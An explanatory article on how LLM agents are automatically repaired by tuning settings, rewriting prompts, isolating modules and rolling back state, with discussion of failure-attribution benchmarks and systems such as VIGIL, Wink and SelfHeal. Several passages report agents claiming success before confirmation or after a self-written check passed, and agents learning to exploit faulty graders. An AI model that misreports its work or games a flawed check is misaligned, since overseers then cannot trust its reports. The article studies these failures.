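# Automated repair in LLM agents: tuning settings, rewriting prompts, isolating modules and rolling back state

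## What an agent can change about itself, and what each repair assumes

In automated repair, an LLM agent, or software attached to it, corrects a fault in the agent's behaviour without a person making the change. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. For instance, a shop's support agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order with one tool, converts a currency with another and writes a reply that quotes a refund. If the refund is wrong, a repair could change any of several things.

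A model's knowledge and learned behavior are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. The usual automated repairs don't change the weights. They change the harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory, settings and control code. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output, and the prompt is the part of the context that holds standing instructions, including any rules the agent has written for itself. A hyperparameter is a setting outside the weights, such as which model to call, the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the reasoning effort, the context size or the number of retries after an error. A module is a separable part of the system, such as a tool, a memory store or one of several agents.

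State is whatever persists from one step to the next. It includes the conversation, memory, files and configuration, and any outside systems the agent has changed. For example, a refund the agent has already paid out is part of the state.

A system can tune a hyperparameter, rewrite the prompt, isolate a module from the rest, or roll back state. It rolls back state by restoring a checkpoint (a saved copy of part of the state) or by taking actions that reverse earlier ones.

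### The repair cycle

A repair is one step in a cycle, whatever it changes. The system detects that something has gone wrong, tries to diagnose the cause, makes the repair, and then validates it. Some systems validate before the change takes effect, others after. Validation tests the change on the case that failed and on cases that already worked, to check for regression, where a change breaks behaviour that was fine before.

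Engineers described this cycle well before language models. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for the people who maintained them, and proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that governs the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes systems that would configure, tune, heal and defend themselves. Each component would have an "autonomic manager" that monitors it, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it.

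Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then studies the log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a programmer, who debugs it. The system didn't need to know the cause to go back. It only needed good reason to think that the upgrade had introduced it. Kephart and Chess were warier about tuning, because a database may have hundreds of adjustable parameters and tuning one large subsystem can have unanticipated effects on everything connected to it.

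The cycle is harder to run on an LLM agent than on an accounting package. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, error codes and slow responses, and an agent can do the wrong thing without producing any of them. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent instructed to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels first and then fails to find a free slot, but every tool call returns a success code.

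The other difficulty is that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so one successful rerun after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose an agent gets a certain refund wrong 30% of the time. Without any repair, a single rerun succeeds with probability 0.7, and five in a row succeed with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17. It takes nine successful reruns in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

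*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same survey, recommends treating any fix as a hypothesis and watching the system over many turns afterwards. ("AgentOps" is their name for the operation and maintenance of agent systems.) In their hypothetical example, a team makes one slow agent plan more efficiently, and that agent then monopolises a resource that other agents need. Their main criterion for a successful repair, a higher task success rate, is less strict than this advice because it can hide new failures. If a new rule repairs ten cases in a hundred and breaks four others, the success rate rises by six points and doesn't show the four regressions.

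The 2026 version adds a small experiment that separates the steps of the cycle. Wang and colleagues wrote 32 tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery and ran each three times, for 96 samples. In 72 of them, they altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent audit record. They scored whether the final result was correct and whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations on the way.

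| Setting | Correct result | Safe operation | Both | Mean tool steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after the run has failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| The same, plus detection during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.48 |
| The same, plus diagnosis of the causal step | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair after the fact corrected nearly every final result but did not improve safety, because the agent had already modified the wrong order. Checking only the final state would have shown 99% success. Interrupting the agent mid-run accounted for most of the improvement. Diagnosis shortened recovery and rescued two more samples, though Wang and colleagues do not claim the additional rescues as a general improvement (p = 0.50).

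However, the 72 faults in this experiment were planted. The detector caught all of them without a false alarm, and the diagnosis identified the right step every time. According to the same survey, language models still fall short at finding the faulty step in ordinary failure logs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when to intervene than about how well faults can be diagnosed.

### What each repair takes for granted

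A repair embodies a guess about the cause, whether or not anyone has spelled the guess out.

| Repair | What it assumes | What tends to happen if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The design is sound and one value is wrong | The error becomes rarer, or moves to other cases |
| Prompt rewriting | Instructions are wrong or missing | The new rule does nothing, or collides with one that worked |
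| Isolation | The fault sits in one part, and the system can do without that part | The system loses a function and keeps the fault |
| Rollback | The fault arose after the checkpoint, lies in what the checkpoint covers, and will not simply recur | The system loses good work and then fails again in the same way |

The repairs ask for different amounts of diagnosis. Rollback needs a time: some moment before which things were all right. Isolation needs a place. Tuning and prompt rewriting need a theory of the mechanism, since a setting or a sentence can only be right in relation to what goes wrong without it. This makes rollback attractive to an automatic system that knows little, and I suspect

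 that is why the accounting system of Kephart and Chess goes back first and diagnoses later.

Rollback's third assumption is that replaying the steps won't repeat the original error, and this can fail unnoticed. Wang and colleagues describe a refund workflow in which a policy-checking agent starts returning a field named "reason" where the refund service expects a "refund reason code". The service rejects the request, and the agent that verifies the refund then fails as well. They propose returning to a healthy checkpoint and replaying the affected steps. That works if the checkpoint restores the old format or the replay includes a correction. If the format changed outside the checkpoint and the policy agent isn't told, the service will reject the replayed request for the same reason.

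A repair based on a false assumption can mask the fault instead of failing visibly. It removes the visible sign but leaves the cause, sometimes because the change only satisfies the test.

### One wrong refund, four possible causes

Suppose the shop refunds the price of returned goods but not the delivery charge, and its support agent keeps quoting too much. Here are four things that could be behind it:

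- The policy stands at the start of the conversation, and the context limit has cut it off.
- The prompt tells the agent to refund "the full amount paid", which may or may not include delivery.
- The currency tool supplies last month's exchange rates.
- The agent's memory contains a note that delivery charges are refundable, which the agent saved after a manager made one exception.

| Cause | Tuning | Prompt rewriting | Isolation | Rollback |
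|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context limit | Cures, if the model can use a longer context | Masks at best | Nothing to cut off | Masks until the conversation grows again |
| Ambiguous instruction | Masks | Cures | No effect | Cures only if a recent edit caused the ambiguity |
| Stale exchange rates | Usually no effect | Masks | Stops the wrong quotes, leaves the rates stale | No effect |
| False note in memory | May mask | Masks | Stops the wrong quotes, loses the other notes | Cures, unless the agent saves the note again |

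Many harnesses keep only the most recent part of a conversation, and Wang and colleagues point out that this "sliding window" may discard early instructions. A larger context size is the right repair, but it may not be enough, because models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context even when all of it fits. Rewriting the instructions in sterner words does not help, since they are still dropped at the same point. A shorter version stays in the window for a few more turns.

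Lowering the temperature does not fix the ambiguous instruction. The model follows one reading more often and the quotes stop varying, but that reading may be wrong. Even if it is right, the instruction is still ambiguous, and a new model or a differently worded complaint can lead to the other reading.

Masking is most convincing with the stale rates. If the quotes run about 3% high, a new rule that tells the agent to deduct 3% from converted amounts will pass every test that day. The rule will give wrong amounts as soon as the rate moves, and once someone refreshes the rates, it will deduct 3% from amounts that are already correct. Retrying the tool returns the same stale figure, and rolling back the agent's conversation and memory does not change a table on another company's server. If the rates are stale because the harness stores them for too long, tuning the storage time fixes the fault.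 Isolating the tool is reasonable if the agent can quote refunds in the currency of the original payment. If it must convert, a model without the tool may use a rate from its training data, which is likely to be even older.

Rollback works well against a false note in memory. Restoring the memory to a checkpoint from before the exception removes the note, but also everything else the agent has learned since, so an older checkpoint loses more. Whether the repair lasts depends on why the agent wrote the note. If it habitually generalises from single exceptions, the next exception will bring the note back. Telling the agent in the prompt to ignore its memory when it calculates refunds leaves the note in place for every other task that uses it, such as drafting the shop's help page.

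The customer sees the same kind of wrong figure in all four cases, but the pattern of errors across customers differs. For example, errors may occur only in long conversations, only on foreign orders, or only from a particular day onward. A repair system that works from a single bad quote doesn't have this information.

### Causes in the system, the model and the orchestration

In the 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues sort the root causes of agent failures into three classes. System-centric causes lie in infrastructure and external dependencies, such as a failed network connection or a database with outdated contents. Model-centric causes are the language model's own limits, namely invented facts, errors of logic and gaps in knowledge. Orchestration-centric causes lie in what they call "soft logic", the instructions and strategies that steer the model and connect it to the rest of the system.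 The classes follow the way companies divide the work, so infrastructure engineers, machine-learning engineers and agent developers each receive the failures they can act on.

The stale rates are a system-centric cause, and the ambiguous instruction is an orchestration-centric one. The context limit is harder to classify. The survey presents its classes as independent dimensions, but its list of causes for memory failures puts infrastructure limits on context size under the system, limits of the context window under the model, and poor compression of the context under orchestration. Each of these descriptions points to a different change, which matters more for a repair program than for a team of people, who can consult each other.

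The survey's more useful warning is against blaming the model too early for what may be bad data or a bad prompt. It is also possible to blame the data or the prompt when the model is at fault. Suppose the model has the policy in its context, clear instructions, current rates and accurate memory, and still gets the subtraction wrong. None of the four repairs can fix that weakness, because none of them changes the model's weights. They can work around it by sending all arithmetic to a calculator or increasing the reasoning effort. Tuning can even swap in a stronger model, but that replaces the weak model without repairing it. Wang and colleagues do include retraining by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model according to rewards for its results) among their remedies for reasoning failures, and that does change the model itself.

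### One full cycle: VIGIL and the reminder agent

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that goes through the whole cycle on behalf of another agent. The program reads the other agent's logs, looks for signs of trouble and proposes changes to the prompt and the code, but does no work for users itself. Cruz built a synthetic reminder agent, Robin-A, to test it. Robin-A reads a request such as "Remind me in 30 minutes", schedules the reminder through a tool and confirms this in a pop-up message. Its log held 12 events from a 24-hour window.

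VIGIL detects failures using fixed rules, without a language model. The rules give every event an emotional label and an intensity between 0 and 1. A success counts as relief and a delay as anxiety, while a failure with a delay of 180 seconds might count as frustration at 0.9. These scores represent severity, and Cruz does not claim that the program feels anything. They decay exponentially with a half-life of 12 hours. Frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 creates a "thorn", VIGIL's term for a failure that needs repair.

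If the threshold applies to the faded score, as Cruz's description suggests, a frustration score of 0.9 drops below 0.4 after about 14 hours without new events. A fault in a function that nobody uses overnight would then disappear from the diagnosis without being repaired.

In Robin-A's log, VIGIL measured an average delay of 97 seconds between the call to the reminder tool and the receipt from the tool's server. Robin-A reported success immediately every time, before any confirmation arrived. No task crashed, so a monitor that watched for exceptions would have detected nothing. Some timestamps were in local time and others in UTC, which Cruz acknowledges made the delay calculations unreliable.

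Then VIGIL's diagnostic tool failed because one of its functions passed the argument "hours" twice when calling another, which Python does not allow. VIGIL caught the error message, fell back on the scores it had already stored, and produced a provisional diagnosis that pointed to the unconfirmed success messages. It also suggested either removing the redundant argument from the call or giving the argument a default value in the function that receives it. Only the first fix would work as described, because Python raises an error when an argument is passed twice, even if it has a default value. A person made the correction and ran VIGIL again, which seems to contradict Cruz's later statement that the recovery required no external intervention.

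Once the tool was fixed, VIGIL produced its repairs. It divides an agent's prompt into a protected block, which holds the agent's core identity, and an adaptive section, which VIGIL may rewrite. If a proposed prompt changes even one byte of the protected block, VIGIL abandons the change. This check preserves the block's wording, but a new rule in the adaptive section can still contradict an old one in the protected block. Under the new rules, Robin-A would hold back success messages until the receipt arrived, record the delay, put all timestamps in UTC, retry a failed tool call once after a pause, and report repeated failures with a stable error code. VIGIL also drafted a code module with functions for the same purposes, including one that waits for the receipt and one that releases the success message only afterwards. It wrote these proposals to files and did not change the running agent.

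For validation, Robin-A ran again with the changes in place. Cruz reports that premature success messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, frustration events from eight to none, and mean latency from 97 seconds to 8.

The first result is plausible because the fault was that Robin-A did not wait for a receipt, and the new code makes it wait. The fall in frustration events adds little evidence, because VIGIL's rules derive those events from the same log.

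Cruz reports lower latency after the repair but gives no evidence that the repair caused the drop. None of the listed changes would make the server answer faster. Waiting for a receipt delays the message to the user without making the receipt arrive sooner, and retrying after a pause adds time. Cleaning up the timestamps doesn't obviously explain the difference between 97 and 8 seconds either, because confusing local time with UTC normally puts a clock out by whole or half hours. The server may have been faster the second time, or "latency" in the results table may measure something other than the earlier delay.

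The demonstration supports the fairly modest claim that fixed rules applied to a log can find a fault that raises no error, and that a program can turn that finding into a specific and sensible proposal. It covered one synthetic agent, observed once before the repair and once after, and the program that proposed the repair also judged the result. Cruz reports no separate test for regressions, and acknowledges that a person must start each cycle and that VIGIL does not yet correct an agent while it runs. Kephart and Chess expected autonomic systems to advise human administrators before anyone trusted them to act, and this version of VIGIL is at that advisory stage.

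In a later version on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, Cruz runs a larger evaluation, testing VIGIL on a simulated fleet of 20 agents over seven episodes and on 100 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. VIGIL was the only one of four monitoring systems to detect new kinds of failure in the fleet. On the recorded runs, a language model acting as judge gave VIGIL's proposals 4.20 out of 5 for correctness, and all 100 code changes ran without error in a clean environment. None of these results compare an agent's behaviour before and after a repair, which the reminder test at least tried to measure.

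## Finding the cause: why a failed run does not say what to repair

After a failed run, a repair program usually has a log of what the agent did and a score that marks the result as wrong. The log may contain dozens of steps, and the score doesn't show which one went wrong or why, so the program has to work that out. It also has to consider that the test that produced the score can be faulty, and the agent may have done nothing wrong.

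### An audit of 74 failed tasks

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a master's thesis by Yusen Hu at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that attempt each task only once and must carry what they learn over to the next. Hu used ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), which collects lessons from an agent's earlier runs in a "playbook" and adds it to the agent's context. Agents with a playbook did not consistently beat agents without one on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools. Hu also found signs that an overgrown playbook can hurt a smaller model's performance.

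Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which analyses its public runs, a task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, often across several applications, and an automatic check written for that task determines whether the agent succeeded.

Hu's experiment could not show why the playbook failed to help, so Hu built an automated workflow to audit 74 tasks that agents frequently failed. The workflow examined run records alongside benchmark internals that agents do not normally see. In this kind of benchmark, the internals include the application data a task starts from and the code that checks the result. An auditor who has the run records and the internals can tell, for example, whether the agent computed the wrong total or the checking code contains the wrong one.

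All 74 reports described problems with the benchmark, and 35 of them also described agent faults that the evidence supported. In the other 39, a program that treats every failure as evidence of an agent fault would have had no established fault to learn from.

The 35 mixed cases pose a different problem. Suppose an agent misreads a spreadsheet, and the checker would also reject the correct total. Teaching the agent to read the spreadsheet properly is a good repair, but the task still fails, so a validation step that reruns the task would discard it.

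Hu warns that the 74 tasks can't be used to estimate the defect rate for all of Toolathlon, because they were selected based on agents' failures. This favours broken tasks, since every agent fails a task whose checker rejects every answer. The 34 tasks outside the sample may be mostly sound. A "benchmark-related issue" also need not mean a wrong score, since the phrase could cover anything from a vague instruction to a checker that rejects correct work.

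An automated audit that finds a problem in every task may also be reporting problems that don't exist. Running Hu's workflow on tasks that agents usually pass would help test this.

### What an agent would learn from a faulty score

Task defects are common even in audits that do not select for failure. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents' ranking barely changed. Defects are more dangerous to an agent that learns from individual failures, because it can turn each failure caused by a defect into a rule. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Jesse Hu, Shukla and Huang describe the same danger in reinforcement learning, where treating a task defect as the agent's error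 adds noise that corrupts what the model learns.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic evaluators with human experts on 496 tool-calling tasks from four benchmarks. The evaluators and experts disagreed on 92 tasks (18.5%). Some evaluators accepted only one route to the result, and some language-model judges gave agents credit for work they had not completed.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a telecom benchmark in which a defective tool lets the agent "refuel" a suspended phone line. The auditors constructed 1,120 test paths to isolate the defect. On these paths the evaluator rewards every refuel of a suspended line and fails the run if someone has repaired the tool. An agent that learned from these scores would learn to refuel suspended lines, and a program that repaired the tool correctly would record the lower score as a regression.

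The same audit covers a clinical benchmark whose tool reports success for every requested change to a record, although by design it changes nothing. The grader accepts the tool's message as evidence of the change. An agent could learn from this to treat a well-formed request as equivalent to a changed record. On a real hospital system, it would then report success prematurely, as Cruz found the reminder agent did.

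### Measuring failure attribution

Even when the score is right and the agent did fail, someone still has to find the component and the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of outputs, each from one agent, and defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Researchers then score a method on two measures:

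- Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method names the right agent.
- Step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step.

Some studies also accept near misses. In the notation of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a predicted step t̂ counts as correct if |t̂ − t*| ≤ δ, where t* is the true step and δ is the tolerance.

For example, a refund system has three agents and produces a run of 30 steps. The policy agent writes steps 4, 12 and 25, and it misquotes the policy at step 12. A method that identifies step 25 as the cause has the right agent but the wrong step, even if answers within three steps count as correct. A random guess would pick the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in 30. Knowing the agent may be enough to isolate it, but rolling back requires knowing the step, because a checkpoint from just before step 25 still contains the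 misquoted policy.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs with the decisive error marked in each. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the runs came from two multi-agent systems, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, both running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The best results in the 2025 paper were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% in identifying the step where the decisive error occurred.

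Finding the step that caused a failure is still harder than finding the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which models how an early error spreads through later steps. EMFA had the best step accuracy in its comparison, ahead of the previous leader, CHIEF, on both parts of Who&When (runs from hand-crafted systems and runs from algorithm-generated systems). But every method in the comparison was markedly less accurate on steps than on agents, and across runs of different lengths there was a trade-off between finding the exact step and finding the agent. *DeFA* (2026), another new method, pools the two parts of Who&When, so its percentages are not directly comparable with EMFA's.

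Who&When is small, and its annotators had to infer the cause of each failure from the log. Its successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its makers took successful runs, injected a controlled error into each, and kept only the runs that the error caused to fail, so the cause of each failure is known (*ReCast*, 2026).

Who&When Pro injects errors into tasks that an agent had already passed, so the cause of failure is always the injected error and never an impossible task or a checker that rejects everything. A method can therefore score perfectly without checking for the kind of problem that Yusen Hu's audit found in all 74 reports, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use attribution for repair. Injected errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The same doubt applies to the AgentOps experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the diagnosis traced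 every planted fault to the right step.

Identifying the step that failed also does not show how to repair it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models to explain the failure and state what the agent should have done instead, and a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tests more directly whether a correct diagnosis leads to a valid repair, using online services made up of many small programs. Even when the model had correctly named both the faulty service and the type of fault, between 59% and 75% of the recovery actions were invalid. For models that first retrieved reference material, the range was 40% to 62%. For instance, a model may correctly identify that the payment service has run out of memory but then change a setting that does not control memory.

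### What developers change when they fix an agent

For *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) collected 930 bugs in LLM agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and sorted the fixes into 23 patterns. Only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. On Stack Overflow, the most common fix (13.1%) was to add a missing operation, such as a step that loads data. On GitHub, developers most often changed a parameter value. On the Hugging Face forums, they most often changed an external resource, such as a service address or a login credential (23.3%). Many other fixes dealt with code that new versions of software libraries had broken.

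Prompt faults probably make up a larger share of failures in agents that already run than they do in these figures, because the sample leans towards bugs that people ask about in public. Crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by more than ten to one on Stack Overflow, and a badly worded instruction rarely causes a crash. The figures may therefore understate the value of repair systems that can only rewrite a prompt.

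Wrong outputs are also harder to trace. In one Stack Overflow post, an agent could not answer "What's my name?" although the user had given the name earlier. The agent's memory was intact, because it answered correctly when the user asked "Do you know my name?". The model was reacting to the wording, and the behaviour also varied between model providers. A program that mistook this for a memory fault and reset or replaced the memory would have changed a part that already worked.

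To test automatic repair on such cases, Islam and colleagues built AgentDefect, a set of 37 bugs that produce wrong output and no error message. Their repair system, SelfHeal, uses two agents. A fix agent proposes corrected code, using web searches and rules drawn from the 23 patterns. A critic agent accepts the code or sends it back with reasons, for up to three rounds. SelfHeal fixed 22 of the 37 bugs with Gemini 3 Pro, 21 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 it fixed six more than SWE-agent. SelfHeal fixed seven fewer bugs without the rules and five fewer without web search.

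SelfHeal had help that a repair program would not have in real use. Its fix agent received a human-checked sentence stating what the code was supposed to do, and its critic received the test code that Islam and colleagues had written to evaluate the fixes. Even with this help, the best version failed to fix 15 of the 37 bugs.

### Wink: classifying the failure while the agent runs

Wink is a system at Meta that monitors coding agents used by the company's engineers. Every few steps, a language model reads the run so far and looks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's request, looping, and repeatedly failing to call a tool correctly. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Wink* that about 29% of some 43,000 runs contained at least one of these.

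When the observer finds one, Wink adds an instruction, hidden from the user, to the agent's context. For example, if an agent keeps rereading an unchanged file, the instruction is to stop and use the copy already in its history.

Nanda and colleagues tested Wink on live traffic for 15 days, using half of it as a control group. Another language model read the 15 steps after each intervention and judged whether the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. It counted 91% of 5,194 runs with a single intervention as recovered, and 79% of 5,360 runs with several. In a manual check of a few dozen runs, 86% of the judge's "recovered" verdicts were right. At that rate, the judge would have been right to count about 78 of every 100 single-intervention runs as recovered. It also counted unclear cases as failures, so it may have missed some recoveries.

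A more serious weakness of the recovery rates is that they cover only runs in which Wink intervened, and some of those agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the guidance arrived late and the agent recovered without it. The observer runs in parallel to avoid delaying the agent, so its advice can be out of date when it arrives.

Comparing the two halves of the traffic avoids this problem and shows much smaller gains. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls. Engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These averages include sessions where nothing went wrong, so the effect on troubled sessions was probably larger.

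In a separate comparison, the observer flagged misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when Wink could intervene and in 18.6% when it could only monitor. The difference is probably real, but the reported p-value of 0.00003 overstates the certainty because the test treats every check as independent, even though runs averaged more than five checks each.

Wink's categories describe symptoms. A tool call can fail because the agent passed a wrong argument or because the tool is broken, and advice to the agent helps only in the first case. Of the unrecovered runs that Nanda and colleagues examined by hand, 19% involved a mechanical failure in the code editor or a tool.

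### Diagnosis Before Recovery: matching the repair to the failure

Pan Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, make the diagnosis before the agent goes into use, once for each family of tasks. Their system, DARC, runs the agent on a set of development tasks and identifies the dominant kind of failure. It then removes from a fixed library every repair that cannot address that kind of failure, and tries the remaining repairs on training tasks. Finally it picks the sequence of repairs π with the highest value of

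J(π) = success(π) − λ · max(0, cost(π) − τ)

Here τ is the cost of a standard attempt, and λ is the weight on any cost above τ. The sequence of repairs then stays fixed. The agent tries the first and moves to the next only if that repair fails.

The tests covered three task families. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, agents often chose actions that were impossible at the time, so the repair ranked the permitted actions and showed the agent the top 12. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents lacked procedures that span several apps, and the repair supplied them. In financial extraction tasks, agents broke strict format rules, and the repair added worked examples. Pan Wang and colleagues compared each matched repair with a general playbook and with a repair meant for a different kind of failure.

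| Setting | Matched repair | General playbook | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks solved | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld, tasks completed | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| AppWorld, whole scenarios completed | 53.6% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Finance, accuracy | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The matched repair scored highest in every row, though on AppWorld the confidence intervals overlap. The agent scored 38.0% on the finance tasks with no repair, so the mismatched repair looks more useless than harmful, although Pan Wang and colleagues say that mismatched repairs conflict with what those tasks need.

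In further tests on ALFWorld, the diagnosis made a good repair easier to find, but the gain in accuracy came from the repair. The unrepaired agent solved 39.6% of unfamiliar tasks, and 38.8% when given only the diagnosis. Ranking the actions without the accompanying instructions added 3.7 points, and the instructions without the ranking lowered the score by 0.8, but together they added 49.3 points. A search of the whole library without a diagnosis found an equally accurate policy but had to consider many more candidates.

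DARC also depends on a reliable signal of failure. The agent moves to its next repair only after the benchmark's checker rejects the previous attempt, and on ALFWorld the household returns to its initial state between attempts. A shop's refund agent has no such checker, and it can't reset a customer's bank account. Some of DARC's gain on AppWorld, where it uses a chain of fallbacks, may come from the extra attempts.

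### When the model that erred makes the diagnosis

Asking the model that made the mistake to find it takes less work, but the model may fail without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their own answers to reasoning problems without such information. The answers did not improve, and some models became less accurate because they changed right answers to wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported gains, but several had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

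The difficulty remains even though models have improved greatly since then and agents can now run code to check their work. Turing, a company that supplies data to AI developers, analysed agents' runs on Terminal-Bench 3. The agents had checked their own work in 76.4% of successful runs and 76.8% of failed ones, and they claimed success slightly more often when they had failed. These are the company's own figures, but a plausible explanation is that an agent that misunderstands a task writes a check for the task as it understood it. Misreading the problem caused the largest group of failures, 38%, and in 65% of those the agent claimed success after its own check had passed.

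Outside feedback does not help much if it consists only of a score. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting Future Events*, Kacholia had nine models, including reasoning models, study their own forecasting performance and revise their prompting strategies, but their forecasts did not improve. Forecasting is a hard case because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, and revising the method in response could make it worse.

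More specific feedback has worked better. Pan Wang and colleagues point out that coding agents have an advantage because a type error, a failed test and a timeout each call for a different repair. In SelfHeal, the critic could look up how a library function works and read the test code, and it caught three wrong fixes that the fix agent then corrected. But feedback only helps if the agent acts on it. In the hand-examined Wink runs that did not recover, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the instruction (37%).

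## Tuning hyperparameters: two systems that change their settings

A repair program that can't diagnose why an agent failed can still change a setting and measure whether the agent does better. Most settings are a single number or a name from a short list, so they are easy to change and restore. But a better score doesn't show that the new value fixed the fault, because if the program tries enough values, one will score better by luck.

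### The settings of an agent system

| Setting | Effect of a higher value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model (a stronger one) | The agent solves harder tasks, usually at a higher price | Instructions written for the old model may suit the new one badly |
| Temperature | Outputs vary more | The agent becomes less predictable, though at a low temperature a retry tends to repeat the same mistake |
| Reasoning effort | The model writes more reasoning before it acts | Runs become slower and more expensive |
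| Context size | More of the conversation stays in view | Each call costs more |
| Output limit | Answers and tool calls can be longer | A rambling answer costs more, though a low limit can cut a tool call in half |
| Retry limit | The agent repeats a failed call more often | A repeated payment may go through twice |
| Step limit | The agent can work longer on a task | An agent in a loop spends more before it stops |

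An agent's tools have settings too, such as how long a currency tool stores its rates or how precisely a simulator solves its equations.

A program can only tune the settings that the provider exposes. Some model endpoints (the addresses that receive requests to a model) accept no temperature value, so a program cannot lower the temperature there. Control over reasoning effort can also differ between one company's products. According to Fortune (2026), users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could change the effort level that April, while Pro subscribers to Cowork, another Anthropic agent, and to the Claude desktop app could not. Fortune also reports that from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model adjusted its reasoning to the task instead of using a fixed budget. The effort setting on such a model influences how much it reasons but does not set an exact amount.

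### Palimpzest: searching for good settings

In the MIT master's thesis *Optimizing AI Agents for Automated Software Engineering with Palimpzest*, Li (2025) tunes a system in which a debugger agent and a code editor agent fix software bugs. Palimpzest, the optimiser, treats each agent as an "operator" (one step in a pipeline) and chooses settings such as the model, the temperature and the context size. It looks for a good combination without diagnosing any particular failure.

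Grid search, the obvious alternative, tries every combination of settings. Five models, four temperatures and four context sizes make 80 combinations for one agent. Two agents have 80 × 80 = 6,400 combinations, and testing each on 25 tasks would take 160,000 runs. Li reports that Palimpzest tuned the settings 24 times faster than grid search and at 8.5 times lower cost.

An optimiser generally saves money by testing only some combinations, or by abandoning weak ones early. For example, it could run each candidate on five tasks and spend the rest of the budget on those that score best. But five tasks is a very small sample. A setting that solves 60% of tasks in the long run will solve two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time, and the optimiser may then drop it.

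An optimiser also has to weigh quality against cost. Suppose one setting solves 15% of tasks at $0.50 per task, another solves 14% at $0.10, and a third solves 12% at $0.30. Nobody should choose the third, because it solves fewer tasks than the second and costs more. The first two form a Pareto frontier, which means that no available setting beats either of them on quality or cost without being worse on the other. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much an extra solved task is worth. The first setting costs an average of $3.33 per solved task and the second costs $0.71, but the first could still be the better choice if a failed task costs the user $100.

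Li measures quality by the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and by File Coverage, Report Accuracy and Patch Similarity. Judging by their names, the last three can give partial credit, for example when the debugger finds the right file but the editor writes a bad fix. Partial credit helps because most runs fail. At a success rate of 15%, 25 tasks produce about four successes, which is too few to tell two similar settings apart.

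However, partial measures, such as similarity to the original developers' fix, can favour the wrong setting. A correct fix may look nothing like theirs, and a fix that differs from it by one character may be useless. An optimiser that selects for similarity could therefore improve its measure while the agent fixes no more bugs.

The tuned system scored 15% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at what Li describes as a significantly lower cost than earlier approaches. This was a low score even for 2025. The system finds a setting more efficiently than grid search does, but that doesn't help if the agent can't do the task with any of the available settings.

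### AutoMOOSE: a change of setting for each kind of failure

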